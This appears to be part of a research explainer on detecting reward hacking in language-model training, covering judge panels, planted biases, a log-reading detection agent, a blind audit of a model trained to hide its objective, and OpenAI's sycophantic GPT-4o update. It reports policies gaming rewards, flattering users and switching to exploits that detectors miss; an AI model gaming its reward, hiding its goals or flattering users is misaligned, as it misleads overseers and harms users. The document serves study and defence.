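Correlations measured on ordinary texts may understate the problem, because training changes the texts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Qwen3 policy on school mathematics problems, using its own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted an answer only if all three judges accepted it. In the run where the panel did best, it accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, even though the Llama and Gemma judges supplied none of the reward.

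Using the strict panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. Training on a panel can therefore make both the panel and judges outside it less reliable at rejecting wrong answers.

In mathematics, Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before using the policy's. The same Qwen judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1% when it had to commit to an answer first. This works because the judge can solve the problems and check whether two numbers match. It can't check a short story by writing its own and comparing the two, and Zhou leaves open-ended text to future work.

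Liu and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about adapting this remedy. For its hard prompts, Arena-Hard-V2 already has the judge write its own answer before comparing the two models' answers. The Llama policy trained on pairs still scored 86.2%. In the paper's example, GPT-4.1 accepted requirements that the policy had invented and wrote its own answer to satisfy them. A judge that writes its answer before seeing the policy's output would avoid this error, but it would still have to decide which of two different stories is better.

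### What agreement proves about taste

Model judges seem to share more errors, measured against human judgment, on questions of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges from different companies with three human raters on answers to questions about culture. On task quality, which is easier to verify, models agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other. On two subjective rubrics, this figure was only 58% and 66%, and the models agreed with each other more than with people.

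One error that model judges probably share is a preference for machine-written prose. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people's ratings of human and AI stories differed significantly on only two of 11 dimensions of quality. A model judge's ratings differed significantly on all 11 and systematically favoured the AI stories. The judge gave every AI story a perfect score for originality, among other qualities, although it wasn't told who wrote what. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews highest, but a Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2490.

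Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than disagreement. Suppose a developer considers a genuine gain and exploitation equally likely, and a panel would unanimously prefer the trained policy 95% of the time after a genuine gain and 60% of the time after exploitation. Unanimous approval raises the probability of a genuine gain only from 50% to 61%, while anything less than unanimity raises the probability of exploitation to 89%. Adding a judge makes approval more convincing only if that judge detects exploits that the others miss.

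Evidence from outside the models may help more. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, in which a group of models approved faulty mathematics solutions, also found that showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of training prompts largely prevented exploitation. For jokes, which have no correct answers, verdicts from the chosen readers on a small share of outputs might serve the same purpose, though the paper didn't test this.

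### What would have exposed the case

The Llama policy's refusals were obvious to anyone who read them. If a fraction $p$ of outputs shows an exploit, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an exploit appears in 5% of outputs, someone who reads 60 at random has about a 95% chance ($1 - 0.95^{60}$) of seeing it at least once. If it appears in 1%, they would have to read 299 for the same chance. The Llama policy refused so consistently that reading a handful of its outputs would have been enough to see the pattern.

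The formula assumes that the reader recognises the exploit. Readers will rarely miss a refused essay, but they can more easily overlook a story that only seems deep. If the reader notices only half of the cases, the chance of catching an exploit that appears in 5% of outputs falls to 78% with a sample of 60, and restoring it to 95% takes 119 outputs. Readers also need time, because human raters can be misled when they hurry. The sample should be random, because someone who chooses which outputs to read may favour familiar kinds of prompt. Finding nothing in 60 outputs is compatible with an exploit rate of up to about 5%.

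Counting refusals would have taken even less work. The developer can run the base model and each checkpoint on the same harmless prompts, search the outputs for common refusal phrases with a simple program, and have a person check some of the matches. Using a model judge would be riskier here because the text endorsing a refusal might lead it to score the refusal as a proper answer. The developer can also check more broadly whether each output attempts the task at all, for example whether a request for a story produced a story. The policy trained on pairs could have passed this check, since it attempted the task in the published example.

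The timing of the score gains was also suspicious. With the reasoning judges, reference scores rose slowly until between 700 and 1,000 steps, then much faster. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy for earning high scores. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when exploitation will begin, also notes that a policy with little exploitation at first may find an exploit and amplify it rapidly. A sample without exploitation at step 600 is therefore weak evidence about step 1,100, and the developer should read new outputs after any jump in scores, even when every judge approves.

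The final ranking was also implausible. On the same creative-writing test, a 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 scored 36.4%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, scores of 89.6% and 36.4% against the same baseline imply that the 8-billion-parameter policy would beat the larger model in about 94% of comparisons. On the hard prompts, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored only 39.1%, compared with o3's 86.8%. A small model can improve a great deal at one kind of writing, so an unexpected ranking doesn't prove exploitation. But the policy gained so much from training with a judge of only 4 billion parameters that there was good reason to read the stories before believing the score.

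## Testing a detection method on planted weaknesses

In an ordinary training run, a developer can't easily tell whether a detector's alarm is correct, because nobody knows the outputs' true quality or the step at which exploitation began. To avoid this problem, researchers add a known bias to the reward model. They can then count how often the policy exploits the bias and check whether a detector can find it without any information about it.

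### A clean score plus a bonus

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced CHERRL, a testbed for planting such biases. One judge scores each answer against a rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge checks only whether the answer contains a chosen feature, which earns a bonus:

$$\text{training score} = \text{clean score} + \alpha b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer contains the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. A mediocre answer with a clean score of 0.5 can therefore score as high as a perfect answer without the feature by including it. The average gap between the two scores shows how often the policy's answers receive the bonus. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a gap of 0.1 means that 20% of answers do.

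The team planted four biases:

- Lexical: particular words or phrases, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free".
- Tone: blessings and similar warm endings.
- Self-praise: claims that the answer is good.
- Format: a fixed structure, such as exactly three headed sections.

They trained Qwen3-4B with one bias at a time on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (following detailed instructions) and HealthBench (health questions), for eight runs in all.

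The clean score in CHERRL excludes the planted bias but may still contain others. Two team members graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 points. But they used the judge's own rubrics, so this check couldn't reveal any aspect of quality the rubrics leave out. The true quality of the answers therefore remains uncertain, even though the planted bonus is known.

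### Defining the onset

A policy adopts a habit gradually, so the step at which exploitation begins depends on the thresholds researchers choose. Wang and colleagues track the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers (at least 0.99) that contain the feature. They smooth both over five steps and define the onset as the first step at which each reaches its threshold. They try three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), then take the most common onset among the 12 combinations.

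This definition marks when the policy starts collecting the bonus. That may be before the answers get worse, because the definition doesn't require the clean score to stop rising. The share also overstates how common the feature is, because the bonus lowers the clean score an answer needs to count as high-scoring from 0.99 to 0.49.

| Dataset and bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
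|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The policy never exploited the bias in the other two runs, which used a tone bias on VerInstruct and a format bias on HealthBench. The team suspects both features were too rare on those tasks for the policy to discover them in the time available.

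### Which biases a policy finds first

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature accompanied good work early in training. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If $B$ means that an answer contains the feature, and $T$ that its clean score is above 0.5, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,(1-P(B \mid T))}{P(B \mid \text{not } T)\,/\,(1-P(B \mid \text{not } T))}$$

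A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. Self-praise on VerInstruct had a ratio of 0.53, so if 10% of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, about 5.6% of successful ones would. The team calculated the ratios over the first 60 steps, before any onset.

Policies generally exploited biases with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces good answers and any habit that accompanies them. However, the three earliest biases all have ratios close to 1, so the results mainly show that a policy is slow to find a habit that accompanies bad answers. There are only six runs, and the odds ratio does not account for how common a habit was initially, which also affects how quickly it can spread.

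Raising the lexical bonus on HealthBench from 0.3 to 1.0 also brought the onset forward, from step 133 to step 70. After the onset, how fast a feature spreads seems to depend more on how hard it is to produce. When the team asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers on VerInstruct, while the lexical habit on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

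Arena-Hard, a general test of chat models, would have missed some of this exploitation. The self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on it, slightly above the base model's 10.3, even though its score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. The policy trained on the same data without a planted bias scored 8.5 on Arena-Hard. The team suspects that Arena-Hard's model judge also gives higher scores for some of the same habits.

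### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues used the six exploiting runs to test their Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model that searches a training log for the point where exploitation begins. The log contains each prompt, rubric, answer, training score and step number. It omits the clean score, the bonus and any description of the planted bias. The agent can read answers from any step, count words and other features, run its own Python code, and keep a list of hypotheses.

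In a successful search, the agent first compares answers from early, middle and late in training. It picks a habit that has become more common, such as ending with "feel free", and measures its frequency at a range of steps. It then examines the steps where the frequency rises more closely and reports when the habit began, with supporting examples. In one failed search during development, with a different underlying model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and put the start of a habit at step 631 instead of 116.

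| Detector | Runs missed | Total error in steps | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, best version | 0 of 6 | 120 | 5 cents |
| Claude Code with the same underlying model | 0 of 6 | 198 | 6 cents |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 0 of 6 | 274 | $1.56 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 217, over three runs | 0.3 cents |
| Fixed monitor that also sees scores | 3 of 6 | 300, over three runs | 0.3 cents |

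The best agent had 120 steps of error in total, 82 of them from the gradual format run, where its answer was still within the range. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also found all six cases. With the same underlying model, it had 198 steps of error, but 104 of them came from a single run, so the specialised agent's advantage over it is uncertain.

The fixed monitors did clearly worse. They read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without comparing steps. They missed all three HealthBench runs, perhaps because a polite closing line looks harmless until it turns up in almost every answer.

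A second version of the agent placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench at step 459, one step early, but misidentified the habit as a format template. A developer who trusted that label might have repaired the wrong part of the reward model.

### False alarms

The paper doesn't report how often the agent raises an alarm on runs without exploitation. A detector that flagged every run would also have caught all six. Wang and colleagues could have tested the agent on the two runs where the policy ignored the bonus and the two runs, one on each dataset, that had no planted bias. But even no false alarms on all four would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 53%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, they would need 59 clean runs without a single alarm.

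Some of those clean runs should include large style changes that improve the writing. A developer could create such a run by giving the bonus to a feature that the chosen readers want, such as more dialogue. A detector that flags this run is responding to the change in style rather than to exploitation.

A false-alarm rate measured in one setting may not apply in another. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tested a monitor that reads automatically optimised prompts and flags those that describe a hack. Among prompts that led to hacking no more than 20% of the time, the monitor flagged 4% in a sycophancy task, 5% in a word task and 54% in a multiple-choice test with hints. Most of the false alarms in the multiple-choice test came from prompts that contained an instruction to hack that the model didn't reliably follow.

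*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a limit on monitors that see only the training record. If a run in which every accepted answer is correct produces the same record as a run in which some are wrong, the monitor can't distinguish them, so its detection rate must equal its false-alarm rate.

The detection agent handles this with outside assumptions, for example that "feel free" adds little to a medical answer. In fiction, such assumptions are a matter of taste, so an agent can report which features became more common and when, but not whether the stories improved.

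### How often a flag is right

False alarms matter more when exploitation is rare. If a share $\pi$ of cases are exploiting, the chance that a flag is right is

$$\frac{\text{recall} \times \pi}{\text{recall} \times \pi + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1-\pi)}$$

The Evaluator Stress Test, the edit-based detector described earlier, has a reported recall of 78.6% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. In its test data, 17.1% of cases involved exploitation. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 cases at that share and at two lower ones.

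| Share exploiting | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | 134 | 51 | 72% |
| 5% | 39 | 59 | 40% |
| 1% | 8 | 61 | 11% |

At a 5% base rate, most of the same detector's flags are wrong. Perfect recall would raise the share of correct flags only from 40% to 46%. Reducing false alarms helps more. Akter and colleagues report a recall of 71.3% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1% with stricter checks on the edits, and at those rates 55% of flags would be right.

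A flag is therefore a good reason to run a second test that makes different mistakes. If both tests had a recall of 78.6% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, and their errors were independent, two flags would raise the probability of exploitation from 5% to 89%.

### A blind audit

Researchers who know which bias they planted may design a detector to suit it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem with a blind test. One team at the AI company Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models. Four other teams, who knew nothing about the planted objective, investigated the model.

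The first team invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They trained the model on made-up articles and papers describing these biases, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the biases. It also began to exploit the other five. The team also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

The auditors' main task was to explain one odd behaviour, such as the model ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and to list related behaviours. To succeed, they had to trace the behaviour to the supposed biases of reward models and identify more than 90% of those biases. The table shows how much working time each team needed to discover that the model had learned about these biases.

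| Team | Access | Outcome | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Succeeded | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Succeeded | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but without sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Failed | More than 70 |

Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into features that people can interpret. Team 1 used them to find the made-up documents, which were only 0.01% of the pretraining sample. But Marks and colleagues later showed that an ordinary semantic search with the same query would also have found them. Team 4 noticed strange habits but identified fewer than 15% of them. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out that someone had simply trained the model to have each habit.

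The results suggest that access to training data matters a great deal, although four teams of different sizes are too few to measure how much. The task was also easier than most real investigations because some of the training data described the biases in words. When a policy learns to end every story with a reconciliation, no training document describes the habit. Its developer can, however, test the reward model directly, which the auditors could not do because they were not given it.

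### Why planted biases may be easier to find

CHERRL plants one bias at a time, with a large bonus that is either on or off, whereas a reward model's natural biases can overlap, vary with context and add only a little to each score. The planted features also leave obvious patterns in the text, and the detection agent's tools include checks for known kinds of shortcut.

Planting a behaviour directly in a model can also leave unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared activations before and after fine-tuning in 33 models and identified what researchers had planted in them. It warns that these traces are artificially strong compared with those left by realistic training on varied data. *Diff Mining* (2026) examined a model with the 52 biases from the blind audit and recovered words such as "chocolate" from changes in its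 token scores. Many slight habits picked up over a long training run would probably be harder to recover.

How a weakness is planted also affects how hard it is to detect. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. For code, *Do Synthetic Trajectories Reflect Real Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that monitors generalise better when trained on hacks that arose naturally.

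Planted weaknesses aren't always easier to detect than natural ones. Marks and colleagues trained their model to hide its objective, while some natural exploits, such as refusing to write a requested essay, are obvious to any reader. Still, success on planted biases seems best treated as a minimum requirement, because a detector that misses the word "empower" repeated across many answers is unlikely to catch a subtler pattern.

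In fiction and humour, the developer should plant only features that the chosen readers dislike or don't care about. It also makes sense to try small bonuses and several biases at once, and to have a colleague choose them without telling the person who runs the detector.

### When the detector becomes part of the reward

A developer with a good detector may want to use it in training, for example by lowering the reward for flagged answers. The policy can then earn more reward by either giving up the exploit or switching to a version the detector misses.

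In one experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a small model answered simple questions and earned extra reward for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The detector recognised all of these words except "indeed". When the team penalised answers the detector flagged, the model switched to using "indeed" consistently.

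In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and the detector could identify only one of the three ways to cheat. A penalty eliminated that method, but the model cheated in another way on about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the detector would have missed this cheating.

Ward and colleagues chose settings where penalties have this effect, so the results don't show how common it is. Penalties can still be worthwhile, and human ratings improved in Akter and colleagues' experiments when flags triggered changes in training. But once flags affect the reward, fewer flags are no longer good evidence of less exploitation. Flags can also disappear because the policy has broken down. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a drop in correctness to below half the base model's rate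 as a form of hacking the monitor.

Ward and colleagues instead leave the reward unchanged. They add two sets of parameters to the model, let flagged answers update only one set, and delete that set after training. The policy gains nothing by avoiding the detector, and in the arithmetic experiment cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. They tested this in reinforcement learning only with simple rule-based detectors, so it may work differently when the detector is a language model.

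Using a detector to choose between finished runs weakens it too. Suppose it catches 78.6% of exploiting runs, and a developer trains ten exploiting policies and keeps one it doesn't flag. If its errors are independent, there is about a 91% chance that it will miss at least one of the ten. The developer therefore needs a second detector that isn't used in the reward or to choose between runs.

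## Reaching a verdict on a training run

Every test described so far can give the same result under more than one explanation, so a developer has to find the one that fits all the results. The table lists six explanations and the results expected under each. "Incomplete standard" means the rubric omits something that matters, and a mixture is part genuine gain and part exploitation.

| Explanation | Training score | Panel score, same rubric | Panel's choice without the rubric | Edit test | Blind human comparison |
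|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine gain | Rises | Rises | Trained policy | Score and readers' preference fall together | Trained policy |
| Judging error | Rises | Rises much less, or falls | Neither, or base model | Score falls, readers don't mind | Neither, or base model |
| Incomplete standard | Rises | Rises | Base model | Score falls, readers don't mind or prefer the edit | Neither, or base model |
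| Shared blind spot | Rises | Rises | Trained policy | Score falls, readers don't mind | Neither, or base model |
| Misled raters | Rises | Any | Any | Score and hurried readers' preference fall together | Trained policy, until raters take more time |
| Mixture | Rises | Usually rises less | Any | Score falls by more than readers' preference | Often a slight preference for the trained policy |

The edit column assumes that the developer edits the right feature. In the other columns too, several explanations predict the same result:

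| Test | Explanations it cannot separate |
|---|---|
| Training score | All six |
| Panel score, same rubric | Genuine gain, incomplete standard, shared blind spot |
| Panel's choice without the rubric | Genuine gain and shared blind spot; judging error and incomplete standard |
| Edit test | Judging error, incomplete standard, shared blind spot; also genuine gain and misled raters |
| Blind human comparison | Genuine gain and misled raters; also judging error, incomplete standard, shared blind spot |

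A mixture can look like any of the others, depending on its proportions.

Only people can tell a genuine gain from a blind spot that all the models share, such as the approval Liu and colleagues' policy won for its refusals. Checking whether raters were misled takes slower reading or, for advice, a second rating after the user has acted on it.

The first three columns all depend on language models that make many of the same errors, so they shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence. If the reward model learned from preferences and has no rubric, the two panel columns are also a single test.

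### An invented case

Suppose a developer trains a story-writing model with a Bradley-Terry reward model, and the average score on new prompts rises from 6.1 to 8.4. The developer chose general readers as the standard in advance. A panel of models from three companies rates the trained policy's stories above the base model's 58% of the time.

These two results conflict. A rise of 2.3 points predicts that readers will choose the new stories about 91% of the time, but the panel chose them only 58% of the time. The stories could have improved modestly, or the panel could share the reward model's bias to a lesser degree.

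The developer then runs 800 independent blind comparisons. Readers choose the new story in 51% of them, with a 95% interval from 47.5% to 54.5%.

To find out what the reward model is responding to, the developer lists the habits that became more common during training. Most of the new stories end with a short note praising their own imagery and saying how well they meet the request. When a simple program deletes these notes, the average score falls from 8.4 to 6.9. The base model almost never writes such notes, so its average stays at 6.1 after the same program is run. A second group of readers compares the shortened stories with the base model's and again chooses the new ones 51% of the time.

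| New stories | Score above the base model | Predicted share of readers choosing them | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | +2.3 | 91% | 51% |
| Without the closing note | +0.8 | 69% | 51% |

About 1.5 of the 2.3 points, or 65%, therefore follow one habit that makes no measurable difference to readers.

At least 0.6 of the other 0.8 points probably come from something else that the reward model overrates and the developer hasn't found, rather than from a genuine gain. On the reward model's scale, the interval for readers' choices corresponds to a change in quality between −0.10 and +0.18 points. Careless readers are an unlikely explanation, because they would have to choose at random about three-quarters of the time for a real gain of 0.8 points to produce a win rate of only 54.5%.

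Something similar happened in mathematics, where an answer key made it easier to see. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) trained policies with reward models that score each step of a solution. Some policies earned nearly perfect scores while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. Rephrasing the solutions removed about 43% of the gain in score, but the rest wasn't evidence of better mathematics either, since accuracy had stagnated. Sometimes a single habit, such as writing longer answers, accounts for most of the gain. When *A Long Way to Go* (2023) compared answers of similar length, 70% to 90% of the improvement in score disappeared in two of its experiments.

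The panel should also compare the shortened stories. If its preference for the new stories drops from 58% to about 51%, it was overrating the closing notes too. If it stays at 58%, the panel favors something else about the new stories that readers don't, and the developer can look for that next.

The developer's verdict could read: "About 1.5 of the 2.3 points come from the closing notes, which readers do not value. We don't know the source of most of the rest. Readers may slightly prefer either the new stories or the old ones." The developer would be wrong to write that the stories did not improve, because a test of this size would usually miss a true win rate of 52%, and readers in a hurry may overlook a real improvement, such as an ending that the opening sets up.

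### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced a similar decision over an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which hundreds of millions of people used. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

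The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the results were mostly good:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those of its behaviour.
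- In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the favourable numbers against the testers' unease, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later said this was the wrong decision.

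*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with current and former employees. Users in the A/B test preferred this version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

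By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving acceptably. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with behaviour or personality, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

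In the table of explanations, this case fits best under misled raters, although "misled" may be too strong because users may have enjoyed the flattery in the moment and disliked its effects later. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides experimental evidence of this conflict. Across two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, people rated sycophantic responses as higher quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again, despite the harmful effects named in the title.

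A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have changed the decision, because it would only have measured the same immediate preference more precisely. Testing the model against OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and already discouraged sycophancy, might have changed it.

The episode shows that a vague complaint from expert testers is worth investigating before launch. OpenAI could have investigated this one with little work by testing the model on a few hundred prompts in which users propose bad ideas. The episode doesn't prove that expert testers are usually right. OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well, and without that figure nobody can calculate how much weight their unease deserves.

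### The cost of each kind of error

After seeing the story model's results, the developer could still wrongly accept an exploiting policy or wrongly reject a better one. If the developer had no expectation either way before the test, a 51% win rate over 800 comparisons means there is about a 71% chance that readers prefer the new stories at least slightly. When the developer also accounts for the size of each possible difference, the expected gain from switching is about four times the expected loss. On these numbers alone, the developer should switch unless a loss is more than four times as serious as an equal gain.

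But the test showed readers single stories, and a note that they tolerate once may annoy them when it appears every night. The reward model also overrates something the developer hasn't identified, and this error may do more damage on other kinds of prompt. With so little to gain, keeping the base model seems sensible.

Wrongly accepting a policy can do far more harm when the policy gives advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. It is unclear how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, and they were not confined to the April update. Still, these cases suggest that a developer should require much stronger evidence before releasing a more agreeable adviser than before releasing a more elaborate storyteller.

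Wrongly rejecting a policy wastes the training run and can discard unrelated improvements. OpenAI restored a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to restore an earlier version because doing so would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### What to do with the run

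The quickest remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. Returning to step 200 would have recovered that loss, but the result would still have been worse than the run with the strong judge, which reached 0.316 and was still improving at the end.

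An earlier checkpoint helps only if it has the improvement without the habit. In the story case, the developer should count the closing notes at each checkpoint and have readers compare the most promising checkpoint with the base model. If the notes appeared earlier in training than any improvement readers can notice, no checkpoint will be worth keeping.

Repairing the reward model takes longer because it means training again, but the potential benefit is larger. Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases give a rough idea of its size. Their base model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Each result comes from one run, and a natural bias may have less effect than such a large bonus. For the story model, the simplest repair is to delete the closing notes before the reward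 model scores each story, so that writing them earns no reward.

The right repair also depends on the explanation, since a better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. Even a suitable repair can leave other exploits open. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, describes one in which researchers retrained a judge on the meaningless strings that had fooled it. This cut the average number of wrong approvals during policy training from 655 to 42, but a new search found other strings that the repaired judges approved between 9% and 31% of the time. The developer should therefore repeat the whole investigation after the next run, not just check that the closing notes have gone.

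More human data is worth collecting when the remaining uncertainty affects the decision. Detecting a true win rate of 52% takes about 4,900 independent comparisons, or roughly $4,900 at the price given earlier for general readers. That may be worthwhile for a product with millions of readers, but not if the developer would keep the base model anyway because of the unexplained 0.6 points.

Human verdicts can also be used in the next training run, where their benefit depends on which outputs people judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model trained on its own majority answers. Adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. For fiction, the equivalent might be to ask readers about the stories on which the reward model and the panel disagree most, although this extends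 a result from problems with correct answers to matters of taste.

### Disputes about the standard

Sometimes people agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the run succeeded. Suppose general readers choose the new stories 58% of the time and experts choose them 40% of the time, both in large, careful tests. One colleague calls this progress and another exploitation. Further tests of the reward model can't settle this, because the colleagues disagree about whose taste should count. The developer can settle it for this run by applying the standard chosen in advance, and can choose a different standard for the next run.

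Some disagreements between raters are of a different kind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that raters often answer without having a real preference, or form one on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. Raters can also interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

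These problems need different remedies. To find raters without a stable preference, the developer can show some pairs again a few weeks later and see whose answers change. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Repeating a question won't reveal that raters understand it differently, because each may give the same answer every time. The developer has to ask what they took "the better story" to mean, or replace it with a narrower question, such as which story they would rather finish.

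If stable differences remain after these checks, they are probably differences in taste. Before excusing an odd habit as a matter of taste, a developer can test whether any group of readers likes it. If no group prefers stories with the closing notes, the notes are not an improvement by any of those groups' standards, and the points the policy gains from them come from exploitation.

If one group likes a habit, the developer can offer it as an option. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised users a choice of personalities, reasoning that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. But a habit trained for one group can spread to others who use the same model. OpenAI's goblin habit spread from the Nerdy personality, whose users may have enjoyed it, to people who had never chosen that personality. After training a model for one group of readers, the developer should also check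 what the others receive.
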